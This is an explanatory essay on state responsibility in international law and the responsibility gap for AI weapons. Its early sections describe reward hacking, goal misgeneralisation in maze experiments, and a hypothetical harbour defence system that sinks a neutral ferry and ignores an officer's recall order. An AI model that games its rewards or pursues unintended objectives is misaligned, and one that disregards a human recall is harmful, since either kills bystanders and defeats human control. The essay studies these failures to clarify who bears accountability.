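# State responsibility and the responsibility gap when an AI system pursues its own objectives

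## The question: who answers for an objective that nobody gave the machine?

In international law, state responsibility means the legal consequences a state bears when an act attributable to it breaks one of its international obligations. A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm and no person meets the conditions for responsibility for it. Lawyers developed the idea of state responsibility over more than a century, with soldiers, ships and aircraft in mind. The idea of a responsibility gap dates from 2004, when the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that the people who make and use learning machines cannot predict them well enough to be held responsible for everything the machines do. Both ideas are now relevant to military artificial intelligence (AI) and, since incidents with companies' AI agents in 2026, to civilian software.

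The international lawyer Paola Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, describes the debate over these weapons as one about attacks in which the system fails and hits people or objects the operator never meant to hit. A harder case is a system that works properly but causes harm by succeeding at an objective that no designer, commander or operator chose. Training can produce such a system.

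### State, criminal and moral responsibility

Suppose a navy patrol boat unlawfully sinks a fishing boat from a country with which its state is at peace. Because the navy belongs to the state, the state answers to the other country for the sinking. According to Boutin (2022), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, the state must repair the harm, cease the wrongful conduct and, where appropriate, give assurances that it will not happen again. Nobody has to prove that the crew or the government meant any harm, although some obligations depend on what a state knew or how much care it took.

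Criminal responsibility falls on a person. A commander who orders artillery fire on a market he knows is full of civilians commits a war crime, and a court can imprison him for it. The prosecution has to prove both an act and a state of mind. As Gaeta explains, a war crime is a serious violation of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs how armed conflict is fought, and it must be linked to an actual conflict.

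A person can be morally responsible for harm even when no law applies. A technician who notices that a warning light has stopped working, and keeps quiet because the shift is nearly over, deserves blame if someone is hurt. Philosophers who write about responsibility gaps usually mean this kind of blame, while lawyers who borrow the phrase often mean criminal guilt, so the two groups can misunderstand each other.

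The same event can give rise to both state responsibility and individual liability. Some writers have called state responsibility an unsatisfactory answer to autonomous weapons, and others have called it preferable to individual liability. Boutin rejects the choice because the two apply at the same time. A state may owe compensation even when no soldier is guilty of a crime, and convicting a soldier does not end the state's obligation to pay it.

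### Autonomous weapons and unintended engagements

The most widely used definition of an autonomous weapon system comes from the US Department of Defense directive *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which applies the term to a weapon that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. Weapons that an operator can watch and override also count, if they can attack without the operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, even if software finds and ranks the targets and guides the missile.

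The term "autonomous weapons" is widely used, but agreement on its meaning is limited. Writing on the US debate, Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what it means. A United Nations expert group adopted a report on the subject on 4 September 2026. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?". The US wording is enough for analysing responsibility because it identifies the feature that makes responsibility difficult to assign, which is that no human chooses the particular target after activation.

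The same directive defines an unintended engagement as an attack on people or things that the commanders and operators did not mean to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The definition does not specify a cause. Gaeta uses the phrase more narrowly, for unintended harm caused by a system failure, so what it covers depends largely on what counts as a failure.

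### How training produces an objective nobody chose

Older software follows rules that a programmer wrote. To make it recognise apples, in Boutin's example, the programmer must specify the shape, the colour and whatever distinguishes an apple from a pear. In machine learning, developers instead give the computer many pictures of fruit, and the training process finds statistical patterns that separate apples from other fruit. No programmer writes these patterns, and often they can't be identified by examining the finished system.

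Developers commonly use reinforcement learning to train systems that act. The system tries actions, usually in simulation, and receives a numerical score called a reward. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Developers choose the reward, but they do not directly choose the learned objective, which is the goal the system ends up pursuing. The learned objective can differ from the reward in more than one way.

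The reward itself may be flawed. For example, a simulated air defence that earns a point for each missile it destroys can earn more when the enemy fires more missiles, so training may favour behaviour that provokes launches. Researchers call exploiting such loopholes reward hacking, and its effects can spread beyond the task. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports experiments in which language models that learned to exploit a faulty reward also behaved worse on separate tests of misconduct, unless the researchers took countermeasures. One countermeasure that helped was closing the loopholes in the training environment.

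A sound reward does not guarantee that a system will learn the intended goal either. If two goals call for the same behaviour throughout training, both earn the same score, and the system may learn either one. The difference shows only in use. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system keeps its skills in new conditions but applies them to the wrong goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalises the problem for systems trained to be honest. Such a system may instead learn to imitate the process that grades its answers, even if every grade in training was correct.

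An experiment with a simulated mouse shows how easily an AI system can acquire an objective that nobody gave it. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to find cheese in mazes on a 13-by-13 grid. The agent earned one point for reaching the cheese and nothing for going anywhere else. In most training mazes the cheese lay in the top left corner, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" usually led to the same place. The researchers varied the share of training mazes with the cheese elsewhere from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and added runs with no such mazes and runs with only such mazes. Each run lasted 200 million steps. They then tested the agents on 256 mazes where the two goals led to different places.

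With ordinary training, the agents kept behaving as if the corner were the goal until about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese somewhere else. In a second set of mazes, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, about 1% was enough to prevent the error. The researchers also checked that the agents were still competent at mazes. The agents reliably collected the cheese when it was in the corner, and when it was elsewhere, they scored well on a separate count of visits to the corner, which nobody had rewarded as such.

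A short calculation explains the result. If rewards are scaled so that no maze is worth more than 1, and a share α of the training mazes separates the two goals, an agent that always heads for the corner falls short of the best possible average score by at most α. Real training never reaches the best possible score but stops within some margin ε of it, so the corner-seeking agent passes as fully trained if α is no larger than ε. If the agent is then used where a share β of the mazes separates the goals, and it loses more than C in each of those mazes, its average loss is more than βC, which can be large even though its training score was nearly perfect.

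Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a remedy that keeps steering training towards the mazes where the agent's score falls furthest below what it could have been. In the corner mazes, this prevented the error when only 1% of the underlying mazes separated the goals. However, the remedy works only if the simulator can produce the cases that reveal the error, so it will miss any that the designers didn't think to make possible. The experiment was also easier than real life because the researchers picked the wrong goal in advance and built the mazes around it, so they knew where to look.

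Maze experiments show that an AI system's behaviour outside training need not be erratic. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours, then offered them pairs of objects in 276 combinations. Training had not fixed how the agents should choose between them. Scores for each object, based on three quarters of an agent's choices, predicted the favoured object in about 90% of the remaining clear-cut pairs. Goals from a first round of training also persisted after a second round for a different object, so an engineer who adapts an existing system to a new job may inherit some of its old goals. Mazes are very different from weapons, however, and these experiments did not measure how often a fielded system would go astray.

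"Objective" here describes behaviour. Saying that the mouse has the objective of reaching the corner means that it reliably gets there from many starting points and around many obstacles, and that this predicts what it will do next. It does not imply any wish, awareness or understanding. This definition is enough for the legal question, which depends on what the system did, who fielded it and what those people could have found out beforehand. Ship law offers a precedent for separating legal questions from questions about consciousness. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) point out that courts can arrest a ship and hear a suit against the vessel itself. Nobody thinks the ship is conscious, but its owner may be far away or impossible to find. They also argue for giving some AI systems a legal status of their own, which is a much larger step, and one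 can accept the precedent without taking it.

### The ferry

In a hypothetical case, State A is at war with State C and fields a defence system to protect a harbour. Once an operator switches it on, the system finds and attacks threats by itself. Its engineers wanted it to stop missiles and rewarded it for doing so in simulation. But every radar emitter (anything that sends out radar signals) in the simulation was hostile. Silencing emitters always went together with stopping missiles, and the system learned to silence emitters.

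A ferry from State B, which is neutral in the war, approaches the harbour, navigating by radar. The system sinks it, and 12 people die.

No part of the system failed. The sensors measured the ferry's signal correctly, the software ran as built, and the weapon hit its target. The system attacked the ferry because it had learned to attack emitters and the ferry was one, not because it misidentified the ferry as a missile. Some weapons are deliberately built to attack emitters. Gaeta notes that early loitering munitions, drones that circle an area before they strike, were meant to hunt radars within set limits of place and time. State A did not order such a weapon. In the terms of the maze experiment, its simulation had an α of zero, because no training run contained an emitter that the system should have left alone.

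In a harsher version of the case, an officer notices the ferry in time and sends a recall order. The system receives the order but continues the attack. Again, nothing has malfunctioned. Training had never rewarded the system for breaking off an attack while an emitter was still transmitting.

The same ferry could sink for more familiar reasons.

| Cause | What happens in the harbour | What investigators find |
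|---|---|---|
| Broken part | A damaged receiver reports the ferry's signal as an incoming missile | A component that no longer meets its specification |
| Human error | An operator marks the ferry route as a hostile zone | A mistake in using the system |
| Enemy tampering | State C plants data that labels the ferry a warship | An intrusion from outside |
| Learned objective | The system attacks the ferry because it is transmitting | Working parts, correct use, and a behaviour that came out of training |

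Official definitions do not always distinguish between these. The Department of Defense defines a "failure" as any inability of a system to perform as intended or designed, and lists malfunctions, human error, cyber-attacks and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the possible causes. By that definition, the sinking of the ferry counts as a failure, although no part of the system broke. The term therefore covers both a machine that has departed from its design and one whose design and training led to the sinking.

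State A can replace a faulty receiver, retrain an operator or shut out an intruder, and its other harbours are no less safe than before. But if the cause is a learned objective, replacing parts changes nothing, and every copy of the system will treat the next ferry the same way. Paul Scharre, an analyst of military autonomy whom Gaeta cites, argued more generally that a software flaw in one autonomous weapon is probably present in all identical ones, so a whole fleet can go wrong together.

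The line between a learned objective and human error is the one most open to dispute. Somebody left neutral shipping out of the harbour simulation, and a critic could fairly call that omission the mistake. Boutin rightly insists that technology remains the product of human choices, many of them made during design. The example is consistent with this, because although nobody chose the objective, people made the choices that let it form. Whether those choices were careless is a question of fact that depends on what the engineers knew, what testing could have revealed and what other developers were doing at the time.

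### Four separate questions

"Who is responsible for the ferry?" combines several questions that can have different answers. The question of attribution is whether international law treats what the system did as State A's conduct. Attribution alone would not show that State A did anything wrong, because states often act lawfully, including in war. The question of breach is whether the sinking violated one of State A's obligations.

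Punishment depends on whether an individual engineer, commander or operator did what a criminal statute forbids, with the state of mind the statute requires. A court may have to acquit everyone even where the state itself broke the law. Payment depends on whether State B, or the families of the 12 dead, can make State A compensate them, which is uncertain because a state can owe compensation that no court has the power to enforce.

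## 1907 to 2005: how states came to answer for their armed forces

International lawyers had mostly settled when a human soldier's conduct is attributable to the state long before anyone discussed learning machines. Much of the answer came from one article in a 1907 treaty on land warfare.

### Responsibility for "all acts" of soldiers

Hague Convention IV of 1907 obliged states to follow regulations on how armies fight on land. Under its Article 3, a belligerent that violates the regulations must pay compensation "if the case demands", and it is responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". The article contains no exception for soldiers who disobey orders, and it does not require proof that the government chose or supervised its soldiers carelessly.

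At first, as Gaeta notes, the convention bound its parties only towards one another, and only if every belligerent in the war had joined it. In 1977, negotiators copied Article 3 almost word for word into Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and protects victims of international armed conflicts. Article 91 extends the duty to pay to violations of the Geneva Conventions and of the protocol itself.

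Neither article makes a state pay for everything its soldiers do. If a soldier lawfully shoots an enemy combatant, the shot counts as an act of his state, but the state owes nothing because it has broken no rule. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) writes in its casebook that the law of war holds a state "strictly responsible" for all acts of its armed forces. That phrase is best read as meaning that the acts are attributed to the state, while a claimant still has to show a violation.

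It is less clear whether "all acts" includes what soldiers do as private individuals. Kalshoven (1991), in *State Responsibility for Warlike Acts of the Armed Forces*, argued that it does. He reasoned, in a passage Gaeta quotes, that members of an armed force at war are more likely than other officials to end up in situations where nobody can tell whether they are acting officially or privately. If a soldier at a checkpoint takes a driver's watch, for example, the driver does not have to prove, on Kalshoven's reading, whether the soldier was confiscating it or stealing it.

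The wording supports Kalshoven's reading, since nothing qualifies "all", but other lawyers have understood Article 91 more narrowly. The UN's International Law Commission treats it as confirming the ordinary rule on officials who disobey instructions, which excludes purely private conduct. A 1987 ICRC commentary, which the Commission cites, likewise describes the article as corresponding to general principles of responsibility. If Article 91 only restates those principles, it does not cover purely private conduct either. Gaeta leaves the question open. The answer makes little difference in the ferry case, because the sailors who switched on State A's harbour defence were on duty.

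### Attribution plus breach

The International Law Commission (ILC), a body of legal experts that works to put international law into writing, spent decades on the general law of state responsibility. It adopted the final 59 articles on 31 May 2001, according to Pellet's *The ILC's Articles on State Responsibility for Internationally Wrongful Acts*. On 12 December that year, the UN General Assembly took note of the text in a resolution, *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), and left open whether to adopt it formally later. The ILC Articles are therefore not a treaty, and they bind states only so far as they reflect customary law. The International Law Commission (2007) explains much of the reasoning behind them in a long commentary printed in its yearbook.

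*Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022) uses the standard distinction between primary and secondary rules. Primary rules create a state's obligations, such as the obligation not to attack civilians. Secondary rules determine when a state has breached an obligation and what follows from the breach. The ILC Articles contain only secondary rules, so the same text applies to the sinking of a ferry, the non-payment of a treaty debt and the torture of a prisoner by police.

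Under Article 1, a state is internationally responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits. Article 2 defines such an act as conduct that is attributable to the state and breaches one of its international obligations.

A state can be responsible for an omission. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, that there were mines in its waters and did not warn other states. A state can also be responsible without causing harm. If it has promised by treaty to enact a certain law, it breaches the treaty by failing to do so, even if no other state can show a loss.

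### State organs and bodies with public powers

Under Article 4, the basic rule of attribution, the conduct of any state organ is an act of that state. The rule applies whether the organ legislates, judges or fights, and whatever its rank. After the Second World War, claims commissions regularly attributed to states the acts of their mayors, police officers and administrators of enemy property.

A state also cannot avoid responsibility by reorganising its government. The International Law Commission explains that many countries give their ministries or police separate legal status at home, with their own accounts and liabilities, but that international law treats the state as a single unit. If domestic law classes a body as a state organ, that is good evidence that it is one, but the state is also responsible for a body that in fact acts as an organ, even if domestic law does not call it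 one. Armed forces do not raise this difficulty because, as Gaeta notes, they are typically organs by law, so their attacks are attributable to the state whatever weapon they use.

Article 5 extends attribution to bodies that are not state organs but that domestic law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private security firm that runs a prison under contract or an airline that carries out immigration checks. The state answers only for conduct that uses that authority. If a railway company has its own police force, the state answers for the arrests the force makes but not for the company's ticket sales.

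Once a body falls under Article 5, nobody has to show that the government controlled what it did. The International Law Commission applies the article even to a body with independent discretion. The category is still narrow, because the law must specifically confer public authority on the body. General permission to engage in an activity is not enough. A company does not fall under Article 5 merely by selling software to a navy.

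### When soldiers disobey

Governments did not always agree that they should answer for officials who broke the rules. In 1885 the US secretary of state supported a rule that excused a government when its agents acted outside both their real and their apparent authority. By 1898 Britain and Spain were telling Italy, which had a dispute with Peru, that governments should answer for everything their agents did by virtue of their official position. Spain argued that in most cases no one could prove whether an agent had acted on orders. Without such a rule, a state could avoid responsibility for almost any abuse by saying that it had not ordered it.

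The broader view prevailed and is now Article 7. If a state organ, or a body with public powers, acts in that capacity, its conduct is attributable to the state "even if it exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions". Lawyers call such conduct ultra vires ("beyond the powers"). The state remains responsible even if the official openly broke the law or other parts of the government disowned the conduct.

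The International Law Commission takes its definitive statement of the rule from the Caire case, which a French-Mexican claims commission decided in 1929. Two Mexican officers tried to extort money from Caire, a French national. When they failed, they took him to the local barracks and shot him. The killing was a crime and served no purpose of the Mexican state. The claims commission nevertheless held Mexico responsible, because the officers had acted "under cover of their status as officers" and had used means they had only because of that status. Mexico would have been responsible even if their superiors had countermanded an order.

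In 1880, a mob in the Mexican town of Angangueo surrounded a house with three Americans inside, and the authorities sent troops to end the riot. The soldiers instead fired on the house and joined the attack, and all three men died. In the Youmans case, a claims commission set up by Mexico and the United States rejected the defence that the soldiers had disobeyed orders. It reasoned that soldiers who loot or injure people always break some rule their superiors have laid down, so the defence would leave states with no liability for such acts.

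An official can still act as a private person, as the Mallén case of 1927 shows. A deputy constable in Texas attacked a Mexican consul in the street, and the claims commission treated this as a private assault. He later attacked the consul again, this time using his position as a police officer to take him to jail. The commission attributed only the second attack to the United States, because he had used his office to carry it out.

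The International Court of Justice applied the rule on a much larger scale in 2005, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo's case against Uganda. Ugandan soldiers had killed and tortured civilians in eastern Congo and looted natural resources. The court did not find enough proof that the looting was Ugandan government policy, but it held Uganda responsible because its soldiers had done it, whether or not they had ignored instructions or exceeded their authority. The court cited Article 3 of the Hague Convention and Article 91 of Protocol I as reflecting a customary rule, and it attributed the soldiers' conduct to Uganda "by virtue of the military status and function" they had in Congo. This gives Kalshoven some support, because the court looked at who the men were without examining the capacity in which each had acted. However, it did not have to decide whether a state is responsible for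 a soldier's crime that has no connection with his service.

The International Law Commission points out that an organ's disobedience may still matter in deciding whether the state breached a particular obligation. A state that has to take reasonable care, for instance, may be able to show that it gave sensible orders. Article 7 only stops the state from arguing that the conduct was not its own.

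### Groups outside the state and conduct adopted later

States often act through people who hold no official position, such as volunteers, militias and hired agents. In general, a state does not answer for what private persons do. Article 8 makes an exception if they are in fact acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the conduct that broke the law, so a general relationship with the state does not suffice.

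The leading case on control is Nicaragua's suit against the United States over the contras, rebels who fought Nicaragua's government in the 1980s with heavy American support. Nicaragua wanted the International Court of Justice to treat everything the contras did as American conduct. The court refused in 1986. It accepted that the contras depended heavily on the United States and that the United States had general control over them, but it reasoned that they could still have committed their abuses without American control. For those abuses to count as American conduct, Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the particular military or paramilitary operations in which they took place.

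Effective control is therefore a demanding test. A government may pay for a militia's rifles, and may even be able to end the militia's campaign by withholding payment, without becoming responsible for each of the militia's killings. The government remains responsible for its own conduct, and the court held the United States responsible for the support it had given. The court also attributed a few individual acts to the United States because there was evidence that it had directed and taken part in them.

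In 1999 the appeals chamber of the international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia criticised this test as too strict. In its judgment on Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, it asked whether Yugoslavia had "overall control" of Bosnian Serb forces, which meant helping to plan and supervise their military operations as well as paying for and equipping them. The International Law Commission plays down the conflict between the two courts. The tribunal was trying an individual and needed to know whether the war was international to decide which rules applied, not whether Yugoslavia had to answer for the forces' crimes. The International Court of Justice kept to effective control in 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia.

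Article 7 does not apply to people whose conduct is attributable only under Article 8. A state that gives lawful instructions to a private person does not generally take on the risk that he will carry them out unlawfully. If he does, the International Law Commission asks whether the unlawful act was really incidental to his mission or clearly went beyond it. But a state that had effective control of the operation answers for the conduct even if the people involved ignored particular instructions. The outcome of a case can therefore depend on whether the person who exceeded his orders was a soldier, whose conduct is still attributed to the state, or a hired civilian, whose conduct may not be.

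State-owned companies usually fall outside the rule as well, because international law generally respects their separate legal identity. In one case before the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, a state-owned oil company had in effect seized property. The tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran, because there was no proof that the government had used its ownership to direct it. The tribunal did attribute a company's conduct to Iran where there was evidence that Iran had used its control of the company to achieve a particular result.

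Under Article 11, conduct can also become a state's own after the event if the state "acknowledges and adopts" it. In 1979, militants seized the US embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The International Court of Justice did not treat the initial seizure as an act of Iran, although it held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy. The court held that the occupation and the detention of the hostages became acts of the Iranian state after Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's leader, announced that the occupation would continue in order to pressure the United States, and other Iranian authorities endorsed the policy.

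The International Law Commission treats a state's approval of others' conduct as grounds for responsibility only if the state identifies the conduct and makes it its own, since governments often applaud things they had no part in. A state can do so even for conduct it tried to prevent and deeply regrets, provided it clearly intends to accept responsibility.

### Why attribution does not depend on cause or fault

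The approach behind these rules comes largely from Roberto Ago, an Italian lawyer who prepared reports on the subject for the International Law Commission. Pellet writes of an "Ago revolution". Ago began from the observation that a state has no body, so its physical acts, such as signing papers, arresting people and firing guns, are all carried out by its officials. If attribution meant finding the natural cause of an event, an investigator would always arrive at a person rather than a state.

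Ago concluded that attribution is a legal operation that has, in words Gaeta quotes, "nothing to do with a link of natural causality". A legal rule connects the official's conduct to the state, much as company law makes a director's signature bind the company. In the Caire case, the commission asked what position the killers held and how they had used it, not whether the Mexican government had brought about the murder. Gaeta describes the basis of the rules as functional, because they depend on whether the person was carrying out a function of the state.

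The International Law Commission adopted this position in 2001. According to its commentary, international law sets the criteria for attribution, and it is not enough to find "a link of factual causality". It also uses "attribution" instead of the older "imputation" to avoid suggesting that the conduct really belongs to someone else.

Causation still matters elsewhere in the law. Some primary rules forbid causing a particular result, and a state owes reparation only for injury that its wrongful act caused. The International Law Commission also says that an event must be "sufficiently connected" to conduct attributable to the state, but it gives no general test of how close the connection must be. No such test is needed when an officer fires a pistol, but lawyers have more room to disagree when more steps separate a human decision from its result.

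The ILC Articles also contain no general requirement of fault, such as an intention to cause harm or a lack of care. The Articles are secondary rules, and the International Law Commission left fault to each primary rule, without setting a presumption either way. Unless the primary rule demands a particular state of mind, "it is only the act of a State that matters, independently of any intention". Primary rules differ on this point. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, other obligations require only that a state take reasonable care, and for some it is irrelevant what any official knew or wanted. A general requirement of intent would have changed every obligation of that last kind.

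This differs from strict liability because the ILC Articles alone do not determine whether State A breached an obligation when its system sank the ferry. That depends on what the rules protecting neutral ships and civilians require, particularly whether they forbid all attacks on them or only deliberate or careless ones. If a rule requires intent or negligence, a claim is much harder to prove. Gaeta cites a warning from James Crawford, who guided the final text through the International Law Commission, that the state of mind of people acting for a state is difficult to establish.

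### What a responsible state owes

A state that has committed a wrongful act must still obey the rule it broke, even if it pays damages. Under Article 30, it must also stop any continuing wrongful conduct, a duty called cessation, and offer assurances and guarantees of non-repetition if the circumstances require them. The International Law Commission also applies cessation to a series of separate violations when more may follow.

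Assurances are usually verbal, while guarantees involve practical steps. States have asked for both after attacks at sea. In 1904 a Russian fleet on its way to fight Japan fired on British fishing boats near the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. Britain demanded "security against the recurrence of such intolerable incidents".

The International Court of Justice considered how far the duty goes in the LaGrand case of 2001. US authorities had arrested two German brothers without telling them of their right to contact their consulate. Arizona sentenced the brothers to death and executed them. The United States apologised and described its efforts to ensure that officials would comply in future. The court held that an apology was not enough in cases of prolonged detention or severe penalties, but that the American programme met Germany's request for a general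 assurance. It let the United States choose the means of compliance and accepted that a state may be unable to guarantee that a breach will never recur.

In the ferry case, non-repetition could matter more than an apology. If the sinking was unlawful and resulted from an objective the system had learned, State B would have good reason to ask what State A intends to do about identical systems in its other harbours. State A might have to retrain them, restrict where it uses them or withdraw them. These remedies fit the ILC Articles as written, although State B could not normally dictate the choice.

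Article 31 adds the duty to make full reparation for both material and moral damage. The standard comes from a 1928 ruling by the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, in a dispute between Germany and Poland over a factory at Chorzów. Reparation must, as far as possible, "wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act". The state should restore what it took or destroyed, and pay for whatever it cannot restore. For the 12 people on the ferry, that means money and a formal acknowledgement of the wrong. The duty arises as soon as the wrongful act occurs, before anyone makes a claim.

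The money is much less certain to reach the victims. Under this part of the ILC Articles, states owe remedies to each other, although the text allows that individuals may have their own rights under other rules. Kalshoven examined how states had weakened the promise of compensation in the Hague and Geneva treaties. He saw a partial return to the spirit of the 1907 rule in the UN Compensation Commission, which handled claims against Iraq after its invasion of Kuwait. States had often settled such claims through lump-sum agreements, in which one government pays another a single amount. He considered these agreements unjust to the individuals who had suffered the losses.

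### Rules written for people

All these rules assume that a human being acted. The Hague Convention and Protocol I refer to "persons forming part of its armed forces", and Article 8 to a "person or group of persons". Articles 4, 5 and 7 also mention entities, but Boutin observes that these are collective bodies made up of people, such as ministries and companies. In 2001 the International Law Commission explained that a state cannot act by itself, and wrote that it acts only where "a human being or group" has acted or failed to act. Lawyers now disagree about what that sentence means for a weapon that selects its own targets.

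## 1988 to 2020: mistaken attacks, and whether an honest mistake breaks the law

A state is responsible only if it has broken a rule, so proving that its forces killed civilians is not enough. The main rule in such cases, the principle of distinction, requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants at all times and to attack only combatants and military objectives. A related principle, precaution, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their target. Neither principle specifies the legal consequences when soldiers attack civilians they honestly believe to be the enemy, an error lawyers call a mistake of fact.

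### Four mistaken attacks

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system linked radar tracking to computerised fire control. A US Navy inquiry found that Aegis had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing and sending a civilian identification code. Crew members, under stress, had reported that it was descending towards the ship.

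The United States described the shooting as self-defence and expressed regret without accepting legal liability. Iran sued in the International Court of Justice, and the two countries settled in 1996. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians killed. It paid ex gratia, meaning without accepting that it owed the money. Whether a mistake can excuse force used in self-defence is a separate question with its own standard of care. *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021), a post on a law-school blog, concludes that state practice on this question is too inconsistent to have created a customary rule.

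During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries, which track incoming missiles and can fire at them with little human input, shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a Patriot's software classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April, Patriot operators mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. A panel of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the system operated largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust its software.

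The United States acknowledged both shoot-downs, but neither led to a publicly known compensation claim between states. The principle of distinction does not protect a state's own or allied aircrew, so the incidents are better evidence of how a software error leads to a human error than of how the law on civilians applies.

On 3 October 2015, the crew of a US AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 staff and patients (Hathaway and Khan, *“Mistakes” in War*, 2024). The crew were looking for a building that the Taliban had seized. According to the US military's investigation, they had moved off course to avoid a suspected missile, and their coordinates pointed to an open field. They chose the hospital because it resembled a description from troops on the ground. Later in the flight, the targeting system pointed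 to the correct building, but the crew kept to the description.

The investigators concluded that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict, but did not find that anyone had committed a war crime. The military disciplined 16 people and called the strike a "tragic accident". It made condolence payments of $6,000 for each death and $3,000 for each injury, and set aside $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital.

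On 8 January 2020, about four hours after Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed US troops, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran. All 176 people on board died. Iranian investigators reported that the unit had moved its equipment and failed to realign it with north, so its readings were off by more than 100 degrees. The airliner, which was climbing away from the airport, therefore seemed to be approaching from another direction. The operator took it for a cruise missile, could not reach his commanders, and fired without authorisation.

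Iran at first denied shooting the aircraft down, then admitted the mistake three days later. It later announced that it would pay each victim's family $150,000. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom sued Iran in the International Court of Justice in 2023.

In each of these attacks, someone believed something false about a particular aircraft or building, but the role of the machines varied. Aegis and the gunship's targeting system supplied correct information that people misread or disregarded. The Patriot software gave wrong information, which people believed. The Iranian equipment gave false readings because people had set it up badly.

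### Careless mistakes

Lawyers on both sides of the dispute can agree that a careless mistake does not excuse the state. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic, whose 2020 blog posts Hathaway and Khan summarise, reasons that an honest but unreasonable mistake will inevitably break the duty to take precautions. One of his examples is the 1999 US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The crew believed they were attacking a Yugoslav military supply office, but their map was out of date and feasible checks would have revealed the error. He contrasts this with a NATO attack on a railway bridge in the same war, when the pilot did not know a train was about to cross. But the pilot fired a second bomb, which also hit the train, and a committee advising the war crimes prosecutor split over whether this was reckless.

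In Just Security's *Iran Plane Downing* (2020), the lawyer Evelyne Schmid applied the duty of precaution to the downing of Flight 752. Iranian authorities had apparently discussed closing the airspace to civilian aircraft but left it open. IHL does not expressly require closure, but the discussion suggests that they knew airliners were at risk. They could have moved civilian routes away from military sites or improved communication between air traffic control and the armed forces. Attackers must also presume an object is civilian when in doubt. Schmid concluded that the mistake violated IHL unless Iran could show what precautions it had taken, but that it was probably not a war crime.

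Her conclusion depends on IHL having applied that morning. She thought it did, because Iran and the United States had just exchanged strikes. Hathaway and Khan disagree because, in their view, Iran was not in an armed conflict with any of the countries involved. They consider human rights law the relevant law. Milanovic also found Iran responsible under human rights law, because its mistake was unreasonable.

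The European Court of Human Rights ruled on a similar case, in which a missile fired from Russian-occupied territory in eastern Ukraine destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in July 2014, killing everyone on board. According to FlightGlobal, the court found that whoever fired the missile had "most likely" mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft. It still held Russia responsible for violating the victims' right to life. The court's *Q&A* (2025) explains that Russia had taken no measures to verify the target, and that the court would decide on damages later. The court's president, quoted by Firstpost, called the failure to identify military targets a breach of "the principles of distinction and precautions".

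*Analysis of the ECtHR Judgment in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), by the Ukrainian legal group ULAG, notes that the judges also considered intent. They reasoned that a Buk missile leaves no chance of survival, so firing one shows an intention to destroy the target entirely. An attacker can therefore intend to kill the people on board an aircraft while being wrong about who they are.

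More mistakes may be avoidable than governments suggest. Hathaway and Khan analysed more than 1,300 of the US military's own assessments of reported civilian casualties from airstrikes in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018, and found that the same problems recurred, including misidentified targets and failures to detect civilians. They argue that states have a legal obligation to correct systems that repeatedly produce such errors. If so, a mistake that was reasonable the first time may be unreasonable if repeated after the armed forces have had a chance to learn from it.

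### When nobody was careless

The main dispute is about soldiers who take every feasible precaution and still attack civilians by mistake. Milanovic finds no rule written for this situation, but he infers from the rules as a whole that a state that has followed them all does not violate IHL just because it kills a civilian by mistake. In a brief to the European Court on Flight 17, he and Sangeeta Shah argued that directing an attack at civilians "implies some level of intent", which an honest and reasonable mistake could negate.

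Pacholska finds modest support for this position in two rulings. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which handled claims from the two countries' 1998–2000 war, had a rare mandate to decide whether a state was responsible for violating IHL. In 2005 it considered Ethiopian claims over civilian property that Eritrean shelling had destroyed. It accepted that the damage had occurred, but said the evidence did not suggest "an intention by Eritrea to target Ethiopian civilians or other unlawful conduct".

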